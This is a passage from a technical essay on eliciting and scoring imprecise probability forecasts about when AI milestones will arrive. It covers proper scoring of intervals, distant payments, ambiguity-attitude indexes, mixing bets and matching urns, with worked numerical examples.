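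A different scoring formula won't solve this. The easiest proof to follow is in Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017). The paper is about how close beliefs are to the truth, but its argument applies equally to payments. Any report has two scores, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. As a single-number report rises from 0 to 100%, its score if the event happens moves continuously from the worst possible to the best. So for any interval, there must be a number r that gets exactly the same score as the interval if the event happens.

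Now suppose the event doesn't happen. If the interval scores worse than r, then reporting r never scores worse and sometimes scores better, so a forecaster who believes the interval has a reason to report r. If the interval scores better than r, a forecaster who believes exactly r has a reason to report the interval. If they score the same, a forecaster who believes the interval gains nothing by reporting it instead of r.

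The width penalty can fail in both ways, depending on its size. If the penalty is half the width, a report of 20–60% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.24 if it doesn't, where lower is better. A report of 40% scores 0.36 and 0.16, so the range never does better. If the penalty is a quarter of the width, 20–60% scores 0.26 and 0.14. Someone who believes the probability is 49% would score 0.26 and 0.24 by reporting it, so they do better by pretending to be unsure.

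The proof assumes that a score is a single number, that it changes continuously with the report when the report is a single number, and that no interval can receive a score outside the range available to single-number reports. It also assumes that forecasters avoid a report if another is never worse and sometimes better. Seidenfeld and colleagues had already proved that no continuous, real-valued score for intervals is strictly proper.

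A stronger requirement would be that the honest report's expected score is at least as good as any other report's under every distribution in the forecaster's set. Singh and colleagues show that only a constant score meets it. If a forecaster rules nothing out, the honest report is 0–100%, and its expected score must be at least as good as that of reporting p, for every probability p. But if a forecaster believes exactly p, reporting p must do at least as well as 0–100%. The two reports therefore have equal expected scores for every p. When p is 0 or 1, only one outcome is possible, so 0–100% must earn as much as a correct and certain forecast. The same reasoning applies to every interval in between.

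In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider which of the assumptions could be given up. Giving up continuity doesn't help unless the score jumps almost everywhere, and allowing infinite penalties doesn't help at all. They recommend giving up strictness, so that a forecaster need only find their own belief as good as any other. Infinitely many scores meet this weaker requirement, but under some further plausible conditions, every one of them treats an interval as if it were a single number inside it, such as the midpoint. A score based on the midpoint can't distinguish 50% from 0–100%, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that this makes it useless for finding out what people believe.

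Schoenfield also considers measures of accuracy that are not numbers. Suppose all we know about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 5% and 95%. Its chance of tails is then in the same interval. If accuracy depends only on the belief and the outcome, the interval must be equally accurate whichever side comes up, and so must a belief of 50%. If the interval were more accurate than 50% when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and 50% would be a bad belief even about a coin known to be fair. So the interval is never more accurate than 50%.

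Schoenfield concludes that anyone who derives all rules of rational belief from accuracy must reject the requirement to hold a set of probabilities. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, however, finds that some measures of accuracy do favour sets when paired with some decision rules. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude instead that the case for sets never rested on accuracy. Someone who has tossed a coin many times and someone who has never seen it may both say 50%, but their evidence differs, and a set can record the difference. That seems the right defence of sets for a timeline forecaster too. But it means that a forecaster who publishes 20–40% can't expect a better score than a colleague who publishes a well-chosen number from that range.

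### Scoring one end at a time

Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their own result by adding a fixed penalty of 1 to the Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen. This is the k = 1 case from above, so a maxmin forecaster reports the lower end of the interval. If the penalty is added when the event does happen instead, the forecaster reports the upper end.

Adding the two scores together removes the incentive to report honestly. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who rules nothing out would get a total of 2 for honestly reporting 0 and 100%, but 1.5 for reporting 50% twice. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the second score only to break ties on the first. Honesty is then strictly best for a maxmin forecaster, and for one who applies Levi's rule and then uses maxmin to choose among the reports it permits.

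It is hard to see how to pay a forecaster this way, because a large enough gain on the second score would normally make up for a small loss on the first. An organiser could toss a coin to decide which score to pay, which works if the forecaster thinks about each payment as though the coin had already selected it. But if they consider both possible payments before the toss, the expected payment depends on the sum of the two scores, and 50% is again the better answer.

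The organiser could also ask for every report that the forecaster would find acceptable. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under Levi's rule and any strictly proper score, the acceptable reports are exactly the probabilities in the forecaster's set. This recovers even sets with gaps, such as "either 25% or 75%, but nothing between". But the organiser can pay for only one report, and that payment doesn't reward the forecaster for making the list complete.

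### Scores based on the user's decision

So far, the scoring has not taken into account what the forecast is for. If we know how its user acts on a set of probabilities, the score can depend on that.

The philosopher Jason Konek, who thinks the impossibility results reflect something inherent in imprecision, has proposed a family of scores based on the Hurwicz criterion, which weighs the best and worst expected values, as α-maxmin does. Singh and colleagues object that a single fixed weighting can't reward reporting the exact set. Under the Brier score, for example, a user with α = 0.75 acts on 25% whether the forecaster reports 10–30% or 19–27%. If the forecaster's score depends only on what the user does, it can't depend on which of the two they reported.

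Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) study users who prepare for the worst case. According to Singh and colleagues, they found that good scores and good calibration go together for single probabilities but may not for sets. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines intervals as calibrated if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If a forecaster gives 10–30% for each of a hundred events and 20 happen, the intervals are calibrated. A forecast of 30% for each would not be calibrated, although a maxmin user with a Brier penalty should act on 30%.

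Singh and colleagues' own scheme can reward the exact interval. In the simplest case it works like this:

1. The user announces that they will turn the reported interval into one probability, (1 − λ) × lower end + λ × upper end, and that they will draw the weight λ at random between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster reports an interval.
3. The user draws λ, calculates the probability and takes the best action for it.
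4. When the outcome is known, the user pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the utility that the action produced.

Suppose first that λ is fixed at 0.5 and announced in advance. An honest forecaster loses nothing, because the user takes the best action for the forecaster's actual interval under the announced rule. But someone who believes 40–60% can report 50%, or 30–70%, and the user will take the same action. Similarly, a maxmin user facing a Brier penalty takes the same action for any interval containing 50%. Singh and colleagues prove that every fixed rule has this problem if it respects the rankings that all the distributions in the set agree on.

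When λ is random, the forecaster can't tailor the report to one weight. Suppose the user's action is to choose a number and the user's loss is the Brier score. If the forecaster misstates the lower end by a and the upper end by b, and judges each draw using the same λ for their true interval, the average extra loss is

(a² + ab + b²) / 3.

This is zero only when a and b are both zero, so honest reporting is strictly best, but the incentive is small. A forecaster with an interval of 40–60% who reports 50% loses 0.0033 on average, or about $3 if the best and worst scores differ by $1,000. A forecaster with the wider interval of 18.5–59% who reports the midpoint loses about $14.

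The scheme also needs a user with enough possible actions. The funder can choose only the crash plan or the slow plan, and prefers the crash plan whenever the combined probability is above 28.6%. For an interval of 18.5–59%, that happens when λ is above about 0.25. A report of 25–39% crosses the threshold at the same λ, so the funder makes the same choice whatever λ is, and the forecaster's pay is the same. The scheme strictly rewards honesty only if each probability has a different best action and every way of combining the set has a positive chance of being used.

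The hardest assumption is that forecasters use the user's λ to evaluate their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues intend this rule to settle the forecaster's indecision between reports, but a forecaster who already has an attitude to ambiguity may not want it. Reporting an interval makes the user's action vary at random, which adds the interval's squared width divided by 12 to the expected loss, whatever the true probability is. A maxmin forecaster with an interval of 40–60%, who judges the scheme as a whole, expects a loss of 0.2533 from reporting the interval and 0.25 from saying 50%. Hiding the interval therefore lowers this forecaster's expected loss by about 0.0033, exactly as much as a forecaster who adopts the user's λ gains by revealing it.

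As the previous section described, people's choices between bets show that many of them have their own attitudes to ambiguity. The scheme may suit an institution that can tell its forecasters how to evaluate their reports, or a computer program that follows the announced rule, but its guarantee is much weaker for a contest open to the public.

### Paying for a milestone decades away

All these scores depend on the outcome, which for a timeline question may not be known for decades. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score for a forecast of whether some milestone will arrive by January 2050. A forecaster who has a single probability and misstates it by 10 percentage points loses $10 on average. If the money comes in 23 years and the forecaster discounts the future at 5% a year, that loss is worth about $3 today, which is hardly enough to pay for an hour's careful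 thought.

The timing of payment can also bias the forecast. An organiser who pays as soon as the outcome is known will pay early if the milestone arrives and only at the deadline if it doesn't. If the early payment would come ten years sooner, a forecaster who believes 50% and discounts future money at 5% a year does best by reporting 62%. Paying everyone at the deadline removes this bias.

It doesn't remove the possibility that money will be worth more or less in a world with advanced AI. A forecaster might expect to be rich by then, or dead, or might expect to have lost their job and need every dollar. If a dollar after arrival is worth v times as much as a dollar without it, the best report for someone who believes p is

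pv / (pv + 1 − p).

Someone who believes arrival has a 50% probability should report 33% if the prize would be worth half as much after arrival as without it, 9% if it would be worth a tenth as much, and 67% if it would be worth twice as much. If the prize would be worthless after arrival, the best report is 0%, however likely arrival is. These distortions affect even forecasters with precise beliefs and no attitude to ambiguity. Matching probabilities have the same problem, because the bet on arrival pays only in the world with AI, while the lottery can pay in either.

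Statisticians call the general problem state-dependent utility. Schervish and colleagues mention a case in which a person's preference between forecasts depends on which of two currencies the Brier score is paid in, because the exchange rate differs between the possible outcomes. Seidenfeld and colleagues listed state-dependent utility among the open problems for scoring, even when probabilities are precise. An organiser who knew v could recover the belief by dividing the reported odds by v. But v differs between people, and a forecaster may be at least as unsure of their own v as they are of the date.

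A forecaster's score depends on whether judges rule that the milestone has arrived, so the best report is the probability of that ruling. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the chance of arrival by the deadline is 40%. They also think the judges would recognise a real arrival 80% of the time and wrongly announce one 10% of the time. They should report 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%, which is close to 40%. But if they can say only that the judges would recognise a real arrival 60–100% of the time and wrongly announce one 0–20% of the time, the probability of the ruling becomes an interval of 24–52%. All of its width comes from doubt about the judges. Current definitions of AGI are so loose that a reader could easily mistake such an interval for doubt about AI.

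One remedy is a bet in which no money changes hands after AI arrives. A person who expects AI soon could take $100 now and promise to repay a larger sum if four years pass without it. Ignoring interest, a maxmin forecaster with an interval of 18.5–59% would borrow if the repayment were below about $123 and lend if it were above about $244. These two limits reveal the lower and upper ends of the interval. However, a borrower's need for cash can be mistaken for a belief in early AI. Someone who would ordinarily borrow at 10% a year would accept a repayment of $146 even if they believed AI had no chance of arriving in that time, and would appear to give it a 32% chance. The lender also has to trust that a borrower who expects the world to change completely will save enough to repay the debt.

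An organiser could instead pay in two years, according to how close today's forecast is to what a panel of experts says then. This avoids the long wait and the doubtful value of money after AI. But it rewards forecasters for predicting expert opinion, so a forecaster who thinks the panel will still be wrong in two years does best by reporting the answer they expect from the panel instead of their own.

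Short-run proxy questions are the most practical remedy. Organisers can ask about benchmark results, the length of tasks that AI can complete, or the speed-up of research at AI companies, and pay forecasters within a year or two. These questions can be defined more tightly, and the prize will probably still be worth having when it is paid. They can also expose a bad model within months. A question about the pace of progress would have done this for the AI Futures group's August 2026 distributions.

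Proxy results can narrow a credal set if the theories in it make different short-run predictions. Suppose one theory implies a 20% yearly chance of the milestone and an 80% chance that a proxy is met, while another implies chances of 5% and 30%. A forecaster who puts between 20% and 80% of the weight on the faster theory starts with an interval of 8–17% for the coming year. If the proxy is met, the weight on the faster theory rises to 40–91%, and the interval becomes about 11–19%. A few more results like that would narrow the interval considerably.

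The payment still doesn't test a forecaster's view of how the proxy is related to the milestone. Suppose two forecasters each give a proxy a 50% chance. Ann thinks the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if the proxy is met and 50% if it isn't, so her overall probability is 70%. Bo's figures are 40% and 10%, so his overall probability is 25%. They get the same score on the proxy. A third forecaster who can't choose between their views on the milestone has an interval of 25–70%. If the proxy is met, that interval becomes 40–90%, which is higher and slightly wider.

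## Measuring attitude when the forecaster's belief is unknown

The forecaster in the first section had a matching probability of 0.55 for "an Automated Coder exists by January 2030" and 0.25 for the opposite. The forecaster's belief could have been 65% or 69%, depending on how pessimism affected these answers. If the forecaster was as insensitive to likelihood as the median participant in the Dutch stock-market study, the belief was 87.5%. We can't determine the belief from two answers, because there are three unknowns: the belief, the aversion to unknown odds and the insensitivity to likelihood.

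Several methods assume that the person has one probability for each event and that their attitude to ambiguity distorts it in a regular way. These assumptions let some of the methods measure the attitude and others find the belief, without having to measure both.

### Events whose probabilities must add up

The future can be divided into three periods so that AI arrives in exactly one of them, with "never" counted in the last. Whatever a person believes, the probabilities of the three periods add up to 100%, so they average one third. The probabilities of the three pairs of periods average two thirds, because each period belongs to two pairs. An observer who doesn't know what the person believes therefore still knows what these averages would be if attitude to ambiguity played no part.

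Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2018, use this to define two indexes. If s is the average matching probability of the single periods and c is the average for the pairs, then

aversion = 1 − c − s

insensitivity = 3 × (1/3 − (c − s)).

Someone who treats unknown odds like known ones has s = 1/3 and c = 2/3, so both indexes are zero. Aversion is positive when the matching probabilities are, on average, lower than these values. Insensitivity is positive when adding a second period to a bet raises its matching probability by less than 1/3 on average, and it reaches 1 when there is no average increase.

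Suppose a forecaster gives these matching probabilities for a milestone:

| Arrival | Bet on this period | Bet on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 2030–2035 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| After 2035 or never | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.583 |

The averages add up to 0.90, so aversion is 0.10. They differ by 0.267 instead of 0.333, so insensitivity is 3 × 0.067, or 0.20.

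Suppose that each matching probability equals t + k × belief, as it does if the capacity is neo-additive. The beliefs for the three periods sum to 1, so they drop out of the averages, leaving s = t + k/3 and c = t + 2k/3. Aversion is then 1 − 2t − k and insensitivity is 1 − k, which gives k = 0.8 and t = 0.05 here. A forecaster with the same attitude who believed 60%, 30% and 10% would give matching probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.13 for the single periods, which also average 0.317.

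Once we know t and k, we can work backwards to the beliefs. Subtracting 0.05 from each answer in the first column and dividing by 0.8 gives 30%, 25% and 45%. The same result comes from a formula that uses both columns:

belief = 1/2 + (bet on the period − bet on the other two) / (2 × (1 − insensitivity)).

The formula implies that the method becomes less reliable as insensitivity rises. An error of 4 points in the difference between the two bets shifts the estimated belief by 2.5 points at an insensitivity of 0.2, and by 5 points at 0.6. As insensitivity approaches 1, the answers contain hardly any information about what the person believes.

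There are only four unknowns (t, k and two of the beliefs), so the six answers can also be used to check whether the capacity is neo-additive. If it is, the two bets in every row must add up to the same total. Here each row adds up to 0.90.

Baillon and colleagues extended the approach to more than three periods in *Belief hedges*. The name refers to financial hedges, which combine gambles so that their uncertainties cancel. An event's size is the share of the periods it covers. A collection of events is a belief hedge if each period belongs to exactly half of the events, and if the events containing a period have the same total size whichever period is chosen. Aversion is then 1 minus twice the average matching probability, and insensitivity is 1 minus the slope of the best-fit line of matching probability against size. A forecaster with six periods could answer 12 questions, one for each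 period and one for the other five combined, instead of the 62 needed to cover every combination.

The paper recommends avoiding events with a probability below 5% or above 95%, where people's answers are irregular. This is hard to do for timelines, because whoever chooses the dates doesn't yet know the forecaster's beliefs. Dividing the timeline at 2029 and 2035 may suit one forecaster, but another may assign almost no probability to the period after 2035.

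### Answers in a hurry

If insensitivity reflects how well people grasp the odds and aversion reflects how much they dislike unknown odds, making people hurry should affect insensitivity more than aversion. Baillon and colleagues tested this with 104 students in Rotterdam, who could win €20 by betting on the Amsterdam stock index during a session of about 25 minutes. The three events were a fall of more than 0.2%, a rise of more than 0.2%, and anything in between. For each event and each pair of events, students went down a list of choices between the bet and a known chance of the same prize. The point where they switched gave their matching probability.

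In the first half of the experiment, 62 randomly selected students had 25 seconds for each list, and the other 42 had no time limit. Participants in a pilot without a limit had taken 36 seconds on average. Nobody had a limit in the second half. The analysis excludes five students who missed a deadline.

Insensitivity was 0.15 in the unhurried group and 0.34 in the hurried one. Aversion did not differ significantly between the groups, and was −0.07 in the unhurried group, indicating a slight preference for unknown odds. Once the time limit was gone, the hurried students' insensitivity fell to about the level of the others. People tend to switch options near the middle of a list, so the experimenters spaced the lists to make that habit push answers towards one third and two thirds. The habit would therefore have lowered measured insensitivity.

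Hurrying may also have changed what the students believed about the stock market, but that can't explain the result, because beliefs cancel out in the index. Careless mistakes are harder to rule out, because someone who answers at random gives the same average for single events and pairs, and so appears completely insensitive. The hurried students made more mistakes. Out of six checks, they gave an event a higher matching probability than a pair containing it 0.58 times on average, compared with 0.30 times when the same students had no time limit. The index therefore can't separate a poor grasp of the odds from inattention, and a respondent who rushes through a survey about AI may show either.

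The measurement also assumes that people consider each bet separately, as *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) points out. If someone bets on an event in one question and against it in another, and a random draw decides which bet counts, they have a known one-half chance of winning, like a person who tosses a coin to choose a colour at Ellsberg's urn. Anyone who noticed this could happily accept both bets, and would then seem not to be averse to ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues think that such hedging takes more sophistication than most participants have, though professional forecasters may have enough.

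### Finding a median with two bets

An organiser who wants only the belief can avoid measuring the attitude. The organiser offers the forecaster a choice between two bets, one paying $100 if the milestone arrives before a certain date and the other paying $100 if it doesn't. With a very early date, nearly everyone takes the second bet, and with a late enough date, someone who expects the milestone to arrive takes the first. At some date in between, the forecaster doesn't mind which bet they hold. Economists call two events exchangeable when a person is equally willing to bet on either.

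If the forecaster's attitude turns every probability into a weight through the same increasing function f, then at that date f(P(before)) = f(P(not before)). The two probabilities must therefore be equal, so the date is the forecaster's median, whatever f is. Both bets have unknown odds, so a dislike of unknown odds counts equally against each.

The section on optimism and pessimism described two forecasters who both believed the median was ten years. The one who hoped for AI reported 11.9 years, and the one who dreaded it reported 8.3. Both would choose ten years here, but only if they considered the bet on its own. If they added the $100 to much larger stakes in whether AI arrives, arrival would be the best outcome for one and the worst for the other, whichever bet they held, and they would again answer 11.9 and 8.3 years.

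Measuring the rest of the curve takes more questions. The organiser could ask the forecaster to split each side of the median again, but an error in the median would then carry over into the later answers. Participants might also notice that their answers determine the next questions and try to exploit this. In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui and colleagues instead fix a dividing point in advance. With that point set at five years, a timeline forecaster could find the date that splits the next five years into two equally likely parts, then the date that does the same for all later years. For the belief with a ten-year median and a constant yearly chance, the answers are 2.3 and 15 years. Each date halves the probability on its side of the five-year mark, so half of the total probability lies between the two dates, and the forecaster never has to say how likely arrival within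 five years is.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this in December 2012 with 82 students at Erasmus University, who bet on the temperature in Rotterdam and New York at 2 p.m. on 15 January 2013. The prize was €50, and each student played one randomly selected choice for real. The students' medians averaged 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York. Three answers per city were enough to fit a curve for each student. Longer methods that also allowed for errors and measured attitudes gave similar curves.

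The average curves were also close to 50 years of temperature records, though slightly too cold for Rotterdam, perhaps because its recent winters had been cold. Agreement with the records supports the method only if the students had a fair idea of January weather, because a good method should recover mistaken beliefs as faithfully as accurate ones. An average curve can also look right when many individual curves are wrong, and the students' curves differed widely. No such records exist for the arrival of AI.

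A better sign is that the answers were less noisy, with a typical error about a third as large as in questions that compared bets with sure amounts of money. For 45 of the 82 students, a model with distorted probabilities fitted significantly better than expected utility. Many of the students therefore had attitudes that could have biased a cruder measurement.

For a timeline, the organiser may have to wait until the forecaster's median date to settle both bets, so a distant median brings back the problem of distant payment.

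### Correcting a scored report

Most forecasters state numbers rather than choose between bets. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) proposed a way to correct the numbers people state under a proper scoring rule. The organiser first records what a person reports for events with known probabilities. When the person later reports on an event with an unknown probability, the organiser looks up which known probability produced the same report. In the experiment, people judged statements about, for example, whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

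Suppose the payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, and the forecaster values money by its square root. This makes them risk-averse, so they report about 65% when they know the chance is 70%. If they also report 65% for "AI arrives by 2035", the correction gives 70%. The correction works even if the organiser doesn't know why the person shades their reports, because the organiser can measure the shading directly from reports on events with known probabilities.

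The correction removes the effect of risk attitudes, but the corrected 70% still reflects the forecaster's attitude to ambiguity, because it is the known chance that they treat as equivalent to the event. With the aversion of 0.10 and insensitivity of 0.20 from the earlier example, the belief behind it is (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.8, or about 81%.

Someone who reports less than 50% earns more if the event doesn't happen, so their report depends on how they weight its not happening. Below 50%, the corrected report is therefore 100% minus the matching probability for the event not happening. The forecaster in the table has a matching probability of 0.61 for no arrival by the end of 2029, so the corrected report for arrival by then is 100% − 61% = 39%. The corrected report for 2030–2035 is 35%. For the last period, the matching probabilities for arrival and for no arrival are both below one half, so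 the forecaster plays safe and reports 50%. The three corrected reports add up to 124%, although the beliefs behind them are 30%, 25% and 45%.

Even when people know the odds, they may report exactly 50% too often. According to *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and colleagues tested 93 participants with known probabilities from 5% to 100%, and the participants gave 50% as their answer more than three times as often as they should have. If a person says 50% for several different known probabilities, the organiser can't tell which one a later 50% stands for.

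A fixed bonus can solve both problems. If the organiser adds at least $100 to the payment when the event happens, and uses the same bonus for the known probabilities, the forecaster earns more if the event happens, whatever they report. The corrected report for arrival by 2029 is then the matching probability, 29%. Moving the bonus to the other outcome gives 39%, and subtracting this from 100% gives the 0.61. Six such reports would supply all the numbers in the table, from which the two indexes can be calculated.

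### If there is no single probability

*Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) states that such methods assume a single probability distribution governs all of a person's bets within one source of uncertainty, such as a particular urn or stock index, and that attitude distorts this distribution in the same way for every event. The paper allows that the distribution may be the person's real belief or "merely a mathematical device". It can also represent the beliefs of a "Bayesian twin", who is like the person except that the twin treats unknown odds like known ones.

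The three forecasters in the section on Choquet expected utility shared a capacity, so they had the same matching probabilities: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for early, middle and late arrival, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for the opposite events. From these, the method calculates an aversion of 0.20, an insensitivity of zero, and beliefs of 30%, 30% and 40%. This is correct for the forecaster who believed exactly those probabilities. The other two had intervals of 20–40% and 10–50% for early arrival, but the method gives 30% for them too, without indicating that they have no single probability.

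The 30% is not meaningless, because it is the midpoint of both intervals. Under α-maxmin, an event's matching probability minus that of its opposite equals the lower probability plus the upper probability minus 1. The attitude α cancels, and the formula for recovering a belief becomes

recovered belief = 1/2 + (midpoint − 1/2) / (1 − insensitivity).

The recovered belief is the midpoint, moved further from 50% if the person appears insensitive. The exchangeable-events method gives a similar summary. For a forecaster with a yearly chance of 5–20%, bets on arrival before and after a date are equally good when the date is about six years away, for every value of α. The probability of arrival by that date ranges from 26% to 74% across the set, with a midpoint of 50%, but the medians range from 3.1 to 13.5 years.

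Ambiguity aversion has a clear meaning even when the forecaster's belief is not a single probability. It is twice the average chance of winning that a person would give up to avoid unknown odds. Baillon and colleagues show in *Belief hedges* that under α-maxmin, this aversion equals (2α − 1) times the average width of the person's probability intervals. An aversion of 0.20 could therefore come from a pure worst-case attitude (α = 1) and intervals 20 points wide, or from an α of 0.75 and intervals 40 points wide.

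The insensitivity index doesn't always measure how much ambiguity a person perceives, although economists often read it that way. They do so because, in a credal set that mixes 80% of one distribution with 20% of any distribution, the index is 0.20, the size of the free part. But the index was zero for all three forecasters above, whose intervals were 0, 20 and 40 points wide. Under α-maxmin with three periods, the index is twice the amount by which the midpoints of the intervals add up to more than 100%. If a forecaster is torn between two theories of AI progress and allows every mixture of them, the ends of each interval are the two theories' probabilities, and the midpoints add up to exactly 100%. The index is then zero however far apart the theories are, and an organiser who used it to measure doubt would conclude that the forecaster had none.

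The assumption of a single probability has passed some tests. Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated the question about the median with a prize of €10 instead of €50 and got nearly the same temperatures, as their model predicts. But an α-maxmin forecaster would also give the same temperature for either prize, because changing the prize affects both bets equally.

Changing the events reveals more. Baillon and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every belief hedge gives the same two indexes only if the matching probabilities are neo-additive. To show how the indexes can otherwise depend on the events chosen, they use an example of 90 numbered balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown mix. Both indexes are zero when the balls are divided into red, odd-numbered others and even-numbered others, since all the chances are known, but the indexes are usually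 not zero when the balls are divided by colour.

For a timeline, we can change the dates that divide the future into periods. A maxmin forecaster who gives a yearly chance of 5–20% has an aversion of 0.34 if the periods are the first four years, the next six and everything later, but 0.175 if they are the first year, the second and everything later. A neo-additive forecaster would have the same aversion with both divisions.

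Another test starts from the exchangeable-events method. Repeated splitting leads the same maxmin forecaster to divide the future at 2.8, 6.0 and 9.5 years. If these answers came from a single probability distribution, each of the four periods would have a 25% chance, and the forecaster would be equally willing to bet on the two middle periods or the two outer ones. But their matching probability is 25% for the middle pair and 57% for the outer pair. The outer pair includes both very early and late arrival, so it is fairly likely under every distribution in the set, while the middle pair is unlikely if the yearly chance is 5%.

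None of these tests distinguishes a forecaster with the same set and an α of 0.5 from someone with one timeline and a neutral attitude. The forecaster's aversion is zero for both divisions of the future, their insensitivity is at most 0.02, and when the future is split into quarters, they are almost exactly indifferent between the middle pair and the outer pair. To find the forecaster's range, an organiser needs methods that don't assume a single probability.

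## Recovering the probability interval itself

Suppose a forecaster's probability interval for an event runs from L to U. If the forecaster uses α-maxmin, where a higher α means more pessimism, then

matching probability of the event = αL + (1 − α)U

matching probability of its opposite = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L).

These are two equations in three unknowns (L, U and α), so the two answers can't determine the interval. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) gives the example of a person with matching probabilities of 0.66 and 0.26. This person may have an interval of 50–90% and be mildly pessimistic (α = 0.6), but someone with an interval of 65–75% and an α of 0.9 would give the same answers.

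As the previous section explained, the two answers still determine the interval's midpoint, here 70%, and the amount by which their sum falls short of 1 equals (2α − 1) times the interval's width. Here the shortfall is 0.08, so the interval could be anywhere from 8 percentage points wide (if α = 1) to 60 points wide (if α is about 0.57).

More bets of the same kind may not help, because people with different beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity can agree on the value of every such bet, as the three forecasters who shared a capacity did.

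### Splitting a stake

One way to recover the interval is to let people hedge. In *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, Schmidt (2019) proposes that a person divide lottery tickets between an event and its opposite, at odds q that the organiser varies. Putting every ticket on the event gives a chance q of winning a prize if the event happens, and putting every ticket on the opposite gives a chance 1 − q if it doesn't. The person can hedge by putting a fraction 1 − q of the tickets on the event and the rest on the opposite, which gives a chance q(1 − q) of winning whether or not the event happens.

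Someone with a single probability never needs to split. They put everything on the event if its probability is above 1 − q, the break-even point, and everything on the opposite if it is below. For a maxmin forecaster with an interval of 18.5–59% for arrival within four years, the lowest chances of winning are:

| Break-even point | All on arrival | All on no arrival | Split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
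| 10% | 16.7% | 4.1% | 9% | Arrival |
| 30% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 21% | Split |
| 50% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 25% | Split |
| 70% | 5.6% | 28.7% | 21% | No arrival |

This forecaster splits at every break-even point between 18.5% and 59% and at no others, so the organiser can recover the whole interval from the odds at which they split. If the organiser tries only multiples of 10%, the forecaster splits at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

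Under the other models that Schmidt considers, splitting shows only that the break-even point lies inside the interval. If the break-even point were below every probability in the set, putting everything on the event would be better under all of them, and nobody would split. But a less pessimistic person may refuse to split at some points inside the interval, because splitting gives up expected winnings for safety. In one such model, the person attaches weights to the probabilities they consider possible and dislikes the spread between them. That person always splits near their average probability but may not near the ends of the interval. The observed interval is therefore an inner bound on the true one. Anyone who splits at two different odds must have more than one probability, and Schmidt shows that a larger prize can bring the inner bound closer to the true interval.

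An α-maxmin forecaster with α above one half splits at values between the matching probability of the event and 1 minus the matching probability of its opposite. The two people with answers of 0.66 and 0.26 would both split from 66% to 74%, although one has an interval of 50–90% and the other 65–75%. For them, mixing bets give no more information than the matching probabilities did. Someone who likes unknown odds never splits, however wide their interval, so their mixing bets look the same as those of a person with a single probability.

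Schmidt tried a simple version in Frankfurt with 43 people, who could win €10. An urn held 90 balls; 30 were blue, and an unknown number, at most 60, had dots. About 45% of the participants split at two or more odds when betting on a dotted ball. About 15% did so when betting on a blue ball, although they knew its chance was one third, which suggests how often the method produces an interval where there should be none. Participants also bet on whether the stock market would rise during the session and whether their partner in an earlier game had betrayed them. Nearly as many split over the partner as over the dotted ball. After participants saw ten draws from the urn, fewer split over the dotted ball, and the average estimate moved towards the true share of one tenth.

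More than half of the participants therefore showed no sign of an interval even for the dotted ball. Some may have had a single probability, but others may have been neutral towards unknown odds or attracted to them, or had an interval too narrow to show up at the odds on offer.

### Matching an event to a partly known urn

Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) solves the identification problem by comparing the event with an urn whose chances are uncertain. The urn holds 100 red and blue balls. The organiser guarantees a minimum number of each colour and says nothing about the rest. If at least 50 balls are red and at least 10 are blue, the chance of drawing red is between 50% and 90%.

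The organiser looks for an urn that meets two conditions:

1. The person is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red.
2. The person is indifferent between betting against the event and betting on blue.

Abdellaoui and colleagues call the urn's range for red the event's matching probability interval. It equals the person's own interval if α is the same for the urn and the event. Combining the two conditions gives equal midpoints and

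(2α − 1) × width of the urn's interval = (2α − 1) × width of the person's interval.

The factor 2α − 1 cancels, so the organiser doesn't need to know α. The person with an interval of 50–90% matches the urn just described, while the person with 65–75% matches one with 65 red balls, 25 blue and 10 unknown.

When α is one half, the factor is zero, so both sides are zero. A neutral person finds every urn with the same midpoint as their interval equally good, including one with 70 red balls, 30 blue and none unknown, so the method can't recover their interval.

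To see how the search works, take the forecaster from the first section, whose matching probabilities were 0.55 for "an Automated Coder exists by January 2030" and 0.25 for the opposite. If their α is 0.8, their interval is about 48–82%. The organiser offers one urn at a time and asks two questions about each:

| Red, blue, unknown | Red or arrival? | Blue or no arrival? | What the organiser learns |
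|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | Red | Blue | The forecaster's interval contains 60–70% |
| 40, 10, 50 | Arrival | No arrival | The forecaster's interval lies within 40–90% |
| 50, 30, 20 | Arrival | Blue | The urn is too favourable to blue |
| 48, 18, 34 | Equal | Equal | The urn matches |

In the first row, the forecaster prefers the urn whichever side they bet on. If they dislike unknown odds, this means the urn is more precise than the event, while the answers in the second row mean the event is more precise. The organiser uses both kinds of answer to narrow the search for an urn that matches the event. For someone who likes unknown odds, the same answers would mean the opposite, so the search would go in the wrong direction.

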